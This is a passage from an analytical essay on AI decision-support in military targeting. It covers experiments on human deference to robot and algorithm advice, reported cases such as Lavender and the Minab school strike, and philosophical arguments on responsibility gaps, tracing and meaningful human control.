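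In the first experiment, 135 students faced either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. When the robot contradicted them, they changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about firing in 61.9 per cent. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a contradiction. In the second experiment, with 423 American adults online, people changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. These percentages are shares of decisions, so they do not mean that two thirds of the volunteers always gave in. The final accuracy in the second experiment is worse than guessing, which is possible because most first answers were right, so most of the robot's contradictions were wrong.

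The robot's appearance made little difference. The physical robot had no more influence than the projection, and people changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of cases even when the advice came from a plain machine and appeared in a text box.

The volunteers may not have been unreasonable to change their answers. On average they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and they could not look at the marked photograph again. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. A person who is barely more than half sure, and who believes that a partner is better at the task, has a good reason to change an answer when the partner disagrees. The volunteers' mistake was to believe that the robot was better, since they had almost no evidence for this beyond the robot's description of itself. Their situation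 was close to the conditions Schwarz describes in her three limits, because they had little time to look and could not know how the robot reached its answer.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results cannot show that people defer to machines more than to a confident colleague. They also say that the task was not a model of real military procedures. The volunteers did show some reluctance to kill on advice. Those who had first identified a target as civilian changed their answers less often than those who had first identified it as an enemy.

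### When people can look for themselves

People defer to a machine much less when they can check its recommendation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge the plane by features such as its wing and tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, that was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training, or was still going through it.

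Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure is not directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher ones, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent, who then had no reason to change. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people readier to follow its advice, until they know enough to be more selective.

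This curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so a higher figure is not necessarily worse. Its upper end is also less reliable because it depends on few people. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the right answer. They estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing,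 but it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues suggest military training as a likely cause of the difference but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than chance. The statistical analysis allows for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, and the cadets had volunteered in return for a small course bonus.

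Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. This figure is a doubtful measure of distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count almost certainly includes the many rounds in which a person already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

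### Soldiers who trust the machine less

The largest study of military personnel found the reverse of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli personnel, using a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detail about the intelligence. Shereshevsky (2026), writing as a co-author, describes what appears to be the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

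Shereshevsky uses this result to criticise legal and ethical writers who take automation bias for granted, and the criticism is fair. Schwarz's account of the cognitive limit, for example, relies on general findings about people and computers rather than on tests of soldiers with targeting software. But the study measured how willing officers were to approve strikes, not whether they were right to approve them. Suppose officers approved 60 per cent of the strikes that a machine proposed and 70 per cent of those that a colleague proposed. That would be algorithm aversion, but the officers might still not be checking either kind properly. Similarly, an explanation that makes officers approve more strikes is an improvement only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

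*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a 2024 Australian experiment in which participants had to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios. Software labelled the people and objects on the screen in some scenarios but not in others. The labels did not significantly improve or worsen the decisions, at least in simple situations where participants felt sure of what they could see. This fits the aircraft studies, in which people who could rely on their own eyes were seldom misled.

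Observation can't settle how many civilians' lives a commander should risk to save soldiers, and advice seems to have more influence on such questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers involved to sacrificing all the civilians. After they gave a first answer, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did ten of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again, 16 of them back to their first answer.

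The robot was about as persuasive as the person. It is harder to say how persuasive either was, because no group of cadets answered the question three times without advice, and some people change their minds simply because they are asked again. Even so, the 30 moved easily in both directions, which suggests that many had no settled view of how to weigh the lives and adopted whichever consideration the adviser had mentioned last.

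### From the laboratory to the targeting desk

Experiments with volunteers can show that ordinary, capable adults will give up a correct judgement for worthless advice when they are unsure and cannot check. Several features of these experiments make their figures a poor guide to how often trained operators do the same.

In every experiment that measured changes of mind, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice. A person using Maven sees a yellow box around the object from the start and may never form an independent view. To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues propose that people deliberate before they see a recommendation. The experiments may therefore have included a safeguard that real systems lack, in which case the results understate the problem.

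The researchers also chose what participants saw. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between two problems. A commander may see several plausible targets and give too much weight to the recommended one, or a workflow may narrow the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Experiments that measure whether people change their answers can detect only the first problem. If a target or a reason not to strike never reaches the screen, even a commander who examines every recommendation carefully cannot object to its omission.

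A system's reliability may also affect how often people catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for targeting, more reliable software will make fewer mistakes, but its users will catch a smaller share of them, so the number that go uncaught could rise or fall.

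AI systems may also lead armies to carry out more strikes by proposing more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. An officer who rejected nine in ten of the system's recommendations would not be approving them automatically, but would still approve about 1,800 strikes a year, eighteen times as many as the human-led process could propose. Shereshevsky worries more about this than about automation bias, because armies have often held back from lawful attacks when they lacked the capacity to carry them out, and AI removes that limit even when every recommendation is accurate. Shereshevsky says this part of the argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested whether armies without such systems would have been more restrained.

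### Whether people feel less responsible

People can defer to a machine and still feel responsible for the result. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that deferring can also go along with feeling less responsible. Her term "moral buffer" describes the distance that a computer interface puts between a person and the consequences of an action. She thought this distance may lead people who choose weapons or targets on a screen to feel that the computer is making the decision, and to feel less accountable themselves. Her paper used psychological research and examples to warn designers about this effect, but did not measure its size.

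*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined people's sense of moral responsibility when an AI limited their choices, though with a delivery drone rather than a weapon. The researchers asked 274 online volunteers to oversee ten short flights. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the volunteer had up to seven seconds to choose from a list of six responses. A simulated AI left all six available to some volunteers and greyed out the unsafe ones for others, leaving four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the options. The researchers made the last flight crash whichever action a volunteer chose, then asked the volunteers how far they agreed that they were morally responsible.

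Volunteers with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly, so losing any real alternative seems to have mattered, rather than simply having fewer choices. The volunteers with one option did not shift responsibility to the AI's developer, whose responsibility was rated about the same in every group.

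A soldier who can only press "Approve" or "Abort", as with Fire Weaver, is in much the same position as the volunteers with one action. The comparison is imperfect. Rejecting the only option did nothing to help a drone already in difficulty, and volunteers seldom did it. Aborting a strike spares the people it would have killed, and a soldier who thinks of it that way may feel the choice is real.

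Because the crash was staged, it is also hard to treat these feelings as a guide to responsibility. No available action could have saved the drone, so volunteers with six options had no more control over the outcome than volunteers with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they appeared to have a choice. Designers could exploit this by adding options that make no difference, which Faas and colleagues call pseudo-choices. An operator might then feel guilt, or even suffer moral injury, over a death they could not have prevented. Conversely, the commander in the truck case could feel very little and still be fully to blame.

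Onlookers judge people and machines differently as well. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz described a drone strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk, and varied whether a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone decided to launch or cancel it. Most respondents who were willing to judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot, and over 80 per cent thought the decision-maker should launch, but they blamed the pilot and the machines differently. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval can justify a strike, and are slower to see a machine that way. The machines in the study decided alone, so it did not measure how much people would blame a commander who followed a machine's advice.

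### Twenty seconds a target

The best-known account of operators deferring to software in war concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza after October 2023. Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

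The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, a figure that came from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly identified as militants.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they think it likely that the claim that operators had only seconds was wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

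If the six anonymous officers are truthful, their accounts show that some people worked this way some of the time, but not how common it was. Outsiders cannot question the officers or check their memories against the records. The military has those records but also an obvious interest in the answer, so its denial does not settle the matter either. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because an order to examine every target independently does not set a minimum time, and someone could describe 20 seconds with a file as an examination.

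Even if the officers' account is accurate, it would not be a clear case of automation bias, because the officer who felt like a stamp had no illusions about the machine. According to Abraham's sources, commanders gave general permission to rely on Lavender's lists after the sample was checked, without requiring officers to review the intelligence behind each name. The officers' haste would then have been a policy, set by people who knew and accepted the error rate. This may also explain why Israeli personnel were wary of a targeting system in an experiment while others approved its recommendations within seconds in war. The participants in the experiment were free to refuse and had no strike quota. They also knew that researchers were watching, as a reader of Schneier on Security pointed out.

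### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children (The Free Press Journal, *Minab School Strike*). The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

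The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had published no results when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* appeared in July. Most public information about the findings comes from a September Bloomberg report, which relied largely on anonymous officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in the same week, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having accomplished nothing.

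The central mistake was an old record in the main US targeting database that still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and children's play markings a year later. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, and the unpublished findings may explain the discrepancy.

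Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said on 11 March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Washington Post reported in March that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

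The claims about AI's part in this strike depend on the anonymous officials. They told Bloomberg that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site. They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

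Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target, that a detection model misread an image of it, or that software chose to attack it. It is also not known what the officer who approved the strike saw, or for how long. A slower process may well have caught the error, since at least one analyst had noticed the evidence, but a person working slowly from the same database might also have missed it. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners relied on outdated maps and databases, with no machine learning involved.

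If the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, the failure at Minab was an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. The volunteers in the drone simulation made a different error when they overruled their own judgement to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment could not detect errors of omission, because people who received no advice in a round had no chance to revise their answer. Holbrook's could not either, because the robot gave an opinion in every round. Operators who would do well in those tests and challenge a recommendation that looked wrong might still fail to ask whether anyone had checked the age of the file.

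One disaster cannot show how often this happens. Investigators look closely at a strike that kills more than a hundred children and much less closely at the hundreds of other strikes that day. Some of those may have involved the same mistake with less terrible results, and the software may have made others safer. If the officials' account holds up when the inquiry is published, Minab does show that the danger is real. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some. Staff now have a better reason to expect a warning when a record is out of date, so they may be even less likely to check for themselves when no warning appears.

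## Whether responsibility can go missing

Before the school strike at Minab, the staff who used Maven and the company that built it may each have relied on the other to catch outdated records. If everyone in such a chain had good reason to rely on someone else, people could die by mistake without anyone deserving the blame. Nobody has shown that this was so at Minab. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a case in which blame seems called for but no person meets the conditions for it. They disagree about whether such gaps exist and how much they would matter.

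### The argument of Matthias and Sparrow

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary products, where a manufacturer passes control to buyers by telling them how the product will behave. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer, because no user could have expected that.

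A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Such systems learn by trial and error, so they will make mistakes however well they are programmed. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to be responsible for what they do. He also thinks we can't realistically give them up.

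Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial here. Put together with Matthias's account of control, his argument runs roughly as follows:

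1. It is fair to blame a person for a death only if that person had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were risking.
2. The programmers do not meet this condition. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon can attack the wrong people. And the more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they can foresee, just as parents cannot foresee what their children will do after leaving home.
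3. The commander who sent the weapon does not meet it either, because orders influence such a weapon without determining which targets it picks.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths.
6. An army may use a weapon only if there is normally someone whom it is fair to hold responsible for the people it kills.
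7. So armies should not use such weapons.

The argument's moral force comes from its sixth step. Sparrow thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

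### When a person approves the strike

Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but that a version of it would return when the person relies on judgements software has already made. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons showing which aircraft are hostile and how dangerous they are. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for shooting if an icon is wrong. Matthias similarly thinks that a person cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do.

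The argument can be restated for the truck case if we suppose that everyone involved was careful:

1. The commander could have refused to fire but had no good reason to. The system had a good record, a second report seemed to confirm the rockets, and nobody could inspect the truck before the gunners lost their shot.
2. The developers had tested the model thoroughly and told the army how often it made mistakes. They could not have known that it would misread this truck.
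3. The officials who bought the system had compared it with the alternatives and trained the people who would use it.
4. The software is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So three people have died wrongly, and nobody is to blame.

This version depends much more on knowledge than on control, since the commander could always have said no. It also requires less of the software, which must be opaque but doesn't have to learn in use or have purposes of its own. Matthias notes that developers can test how a neural network responds but cannot directly see what it has learned or failed to learn.

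The restated argument is weaker than the original in one respect. Nobody in Sparrow's example considered whether to bomb those particular soldiers, whereas the commander did consider this truck, or at least had the chance to, so failing to consider it could be negligence.

### Why the software is not a candidate for blame

Most writers agree that the software is not to blame, though for different reasons. Sparrow's reason is that a machine could be fittingly punished only if its suffering could move us to sympathy and we would feel we had wronged it if we learned it was innocent. Such a machine would be a person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

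Toni Erskine, who studies moral agency in international politics, uses a different test. She holds that states and some other organisations can be responsible for what they do although they feel nothing, so responsibility cannot depend on the ability to suffer. In her view, a moral agent has to be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them. The main obstacle for a machine is what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the programming that guides it for reasons of its own. The Phalanx gun can find, track and fire at a missile without help, but only by following rules that people gave it. A detection model that draws boxes around trucks is no closer to having reflexive autonomy. Software agents that write and revise their own plans are a less obvious case, although revising a plan is different from choosing the goal it serves.

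So the claim that the software is not responsible seems true of the targeting systems now in use. But Erskine is mainly concerned that people act as if it were false, which she calls misplaced responsibility. A commander who thinks of the system as a partner in the decision may feel only partly responsible for it. When two people make a decision together, each may be fully responsible for it, but when the commander's partner is a program, nobody takes on the responsibility that the commander disowns. Erskine expects governments to be prone to the same mistake if they start consulting software about whether to go to war.

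Her warning is also a reason to be careful with the gap argument. An operator who believes the system chose the target may sincerely but wrongly feel that nobody is to blame for the result. Telling operators that responsibility tends to disappear when such systems are used could make this mistake more common.

### Looking for an earlier fault

The claim that no person meets the conditions for blame is much easier to attack. A person who has no control when the harm happens, like the driver with epilepsy, may still be to blame because of an earlier choice, an idea philosophers call tracing.

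Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea from one person to a group of people who work with machines. They discuss airliners, which have systems that swerve to avoid a collision when the pilot has no time to think. They say pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and then finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a crash, the pilot may be to blame for not having checked. If the pilot did check but an engineer or inspector had been careless, the engineer or inspector is at fault. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

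The truck case involves at least three earlier choices: officials chose to field the system, somebody decided how far the staff could trust its labels, and somebody set the pace of the work. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon know that it is unpredictable, and so knowingly impose a risk on anyone nearby. The same is true of an official who fields a recommendation system with a known error rate, because the official knows that some strikes will be mistakes, though not which ones.

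Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He argues that errors can still occur even if 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance, so the figure does not help to settle who is responsible. This seems wrong, because people are often to blame for taking unreasonable risks. To judge whether a risk is reasonable, they need to know how often things go wrong, but they do not need to predict when each error will happen.

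Sparrow supported his view with a comparison to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. They say that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him arm the children his group abducted in central Africa are clearly responsible for the children's killings. In their view, giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligence, like handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home.

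Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a responsibility gap outside war. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen anything like it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But nobody had equipped the boys to kill or sent them to do it, whereas an army does both with its weapons.

Tracing, however, can find a fault only if somebody committed one. If the officials tested the system properly, and the staff knew its weaknesses and had time to check its output, tracing further back will only turn up more reasonable decisions. Investigators determined to find a culprit may then settle on the operator, who becomes what M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

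### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller agree with Sparrow that such cases can occur, but deny that this makes a weapon wrong to use. They start with the example of a bridge collapse. If somebody drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But suppose the bridge falls after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. Building every bridge to survive that would use up money that could do more good elsewhere, so perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

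They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable a system ought to be. For some products, this level only makes sense as a rate. Mefloquine, a malaria drug, causes hallucinations in a few patients, and one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug is worse than it should be. The company that sells it may owe that patient compensation, but it is not to blame for selling a drug whose benefits justify the risk.

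On Simpson and Müller's account, public authorities would set a weapon's tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon within its stated limits. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, the weapon might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap".

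They add two conditions. A force that uses the new weapons must expose enemy civilians to a lower risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. When both conditions hold, they argue, the civilians have no complaint about the new risk, just as villagers have no complaint about a dam that might burst, as long as it is less likely to drown them than the river was. On this view, whether an army distributes risk fairly matters more than finding somebody responsible for every death.

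Sparrow and Simpson and Müller disagree less than it seems, because Sparrow also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. So does Matthias, who says that nobody would be responsible if a NASA technician lost a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. For Sparrow, the deciding question is whether such cases are typical of a weapon, while for Simpson and Müller it is whether the weapon makes civilians safer. Simpson and Müller have the stronger position, because people who live near a target would presumably choose a lower risk of being killed over a higher one, even if someone would be responsible for their deaths only in the second case.

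But their first condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because it concerns the total risk from everything the force does, not the risk per strike. Suppose a decision-support system halves the chance that a strike kills civilians, and the army then carries out three times as many strikes. Then *r*₂ is one and a half times *r*₁, and the system fails the condition unless the extra strikes shorten the war enough to offset the added risk. Shereshevsky worries that AI will remove a practical limit on the number of strikes, which could raise *r*₂ in this way. Bo doubts that anyone has good statistics on human targeting errors, and without them an army cannot estimate *r*₁.

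Leveringhaus has a different objection to the claim that somebody must be responsible for each killing in war. One tradition in moral philosophy holds that a killing is permissible if the target has lost the right not to be attacked, regardless of the killer's own responsibility. That might justify a strike on a real rocket crew, but it would not justify one on the truck driver, who had not lost that right, and Sparrow insists most strongly that somebody be responsible for civilian deaths.

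### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have tried to prevent gaps in responsibility by demanding meaningful human control, a standard that Schwarz thinks nobody can be sure of meeting. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 without defining it closely, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to develop a theory of it. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

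The tracking condition requires the system, including the people who work in it, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, we ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, would the system have indicated children near the target if, and only if, they were there? The network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow behind them fails this test even when its answer is right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold rather than demanding perfection.

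The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The condition helps to identify who is to blame after harm occurs, but it must also hold beforehand, so that somebody has both the knowledge and the motive to prevent the harm.

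Whether the truck case passes these tests depends on the details. Suppose first that the developers trained the model on water tankers and rocket carriers from the region, and that it nearly always tells them apart. It recommends no strike until an analyst has looked at the nearby buildings. The commander has trained with it, knows that it sometimes makes mistakes, and expects to answer for the result. But this truck carries its tank under a frame and tarpaulin that make the truck look exactly like a launcher, and the analyst sees no sign that anyone lives in the house. If the truck had looked like a tanker, or the analyst had seen a family, the system would not have recommended a strike. The strike therefore passes both tests, even though it kills three people.

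Now suppose the model has learned to label any long vehicle in a marked block as a rocket carrier. It would have made the same recommendation about a removal van, and the warning about the unchecked buildings does not affect its recommendation. The system fails the tracking test, and would have failed it even if the truck had been full of rockets. The developers know about the weakness but assume that commanders will check every label. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike but thinks the label is based on the truck itself. Nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it, so the tracing test fails too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar mismatch between programmers and commanders, and say there is arguably a responsibility gap.

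It is doubtful that this case leaves a responsibility gap, at least in blame. The developers knew about a dangerous weakness and did not make sure that the users knew. Somebody in the army accepted the system without asking how it recognised a launcher. These are ordinary faults, which the tracing reply easily covers. Nobody would be to blame only if no one could reasonably have been expected to notice the misunderstanding. The strike that passed both tests is a better candidate for a gap in blame, because the people who carried it out had done everything they should. Meaningful human control keeps people in a position to be responsible, but the wrong person can still be killed without anyone being to blame.

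### Whether autonomy or opacity defeats control

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon by setting limits before launch, even if nobody can watch or stop it afterwards. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, send it at night when civilian machines are unlikely to be out, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks.

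Wood thinks a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer anyway is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Nobody can predict where each fragment will go, but we do not say the soldier had no control over the grenade. In his view, the unpredictability of an opaque AI model does not remove the commander's control either. He sets aside weapons that keep learning in the field, the ones Matthias's argument fits best.

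The grenade comparison works when people know how a weapon tends to fail. Soldiers know roughly how far fragments fly, and Wood's commander knows about the bulldozers. An opaque model may have a weakness that nobody has found, so a commander cannot choose a time and place to avoid it. Thorough testing reduces this problem if the test conditions resemble those where the army will use the model. If they do not, nobody knows the error rate there, and officials who field the model as though they knew it are at fault. Opacity therefore tends to shift blame from the person who approves the strike to the people who decided where and how to use the system. It removes blame altogether only when good testing would have missed the flaw.

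Wood also thinks the tracking condition asks for too much. His office thermostat does not respond to moral reasons. If he forgets to turn it up before a visit from a colleague who gets ill in the cold, he has failed in a duty, but he controlled the thermostat throughout. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this. They say that a weapon unable to comply with the laws of war is still under human control if a commander knows this and uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons.

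Wood is more worried about decision support than autonomous weapons. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, from "will-offloading" systems, to which a person hands over the decision. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon responsibly has to think through the whole engagement in advance. With decision support, the machine's recommendation comes first, and the person may simply accept it. Wood considers decision support the typical case of will-offloading, though he says design and training can make a large difference.

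The distinction is useful, but it applies better to how a system is used than to what kind of system it is. A commander who settles in advance which blocks to consider, how confident the model must be and what second source to require has done the same planning as Wood's careful deployer, while one who launches an autonomous weapon on its factory settings has not. Wood also says that people who simply defer to a machine stop acting as agents. If so, most of them chose to defer, or did so because someone else set a pace that left no time to think, and that earlier decision can be examined. Wood (2024) had already argued that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying a military system and for what follows.

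### Blame and answerability

The argument still supports the claim that there may be nobody to blame for a wrongful death when a reasonable risk turns out badly. This is weaker than what Matthias and Sparrow claimed, because it requires careful people as well as an unpredictable machine. The problem is also not new. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the importance of attitudes such as resentment. Some philosophers, including John Danaher, even welcome certain responsibility gaps.

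The argument does not establish a gap in answerability. Matthias says at the start of his paper that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are fit targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. His point about control affects only the second meaning. The elevator company could not have predicted that the executive would miss the meeting, but it can explain why it sold a system that learns by making mistakes. In the truck case, the careful commander can tell the driver's family what the evidence was and why it seemed good enough. The developers can say what they tested, and the officials can say why they bought the system. They all owe an account of their own part in the mistake, even if they did not foresee it.

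Such accounts would give the relatives much of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. Nobody may be able to explain why an opaque model misidentified this truck as a rocket carrier, but the commander can still give reasons for relying on the model. A commander who can point only to the system's output had no adequate reason to rely on it, and is probably to blame as well. So in most cases where a person has no good answer, somebody is to blame.

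Someone may also owe the victims' relatives an explanation and never give it, because the army keeps its investigation secret or has no record of who set the model's confidence threshold. Leveringhaus observes that when it is hard to hold individuals responsible, the state that fought the war can still be held responsible. In Afghanistan, Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage, and prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States paid compensation to those affected, although nobody had ordered the killings. A state that chose to field a targeting system has a stronger reason to explain and pay for the system's mistakes, even if every person involved acted well.

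## How responsibility divides among operators, commanders and builders

A state can apologise to the truck driver's family and pay them compensation, but it acts only through people, and dozens of them contributed to the strike. Most contributions were small. A labeller outlined vehicles in a few thousand images, a developer chose a confidence threshold, an official signed a contract, and an analyst passed on a report. None of them saw the whole process, and many could truthfully say that the strike would have gone ahead without them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials.

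In the problem of many hands, several people may meet the conditions for blame, but each person's part looks too small to matter, or outsiders cannot work out who did what. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets those conditions.

### Why blame does not shrink when people share it

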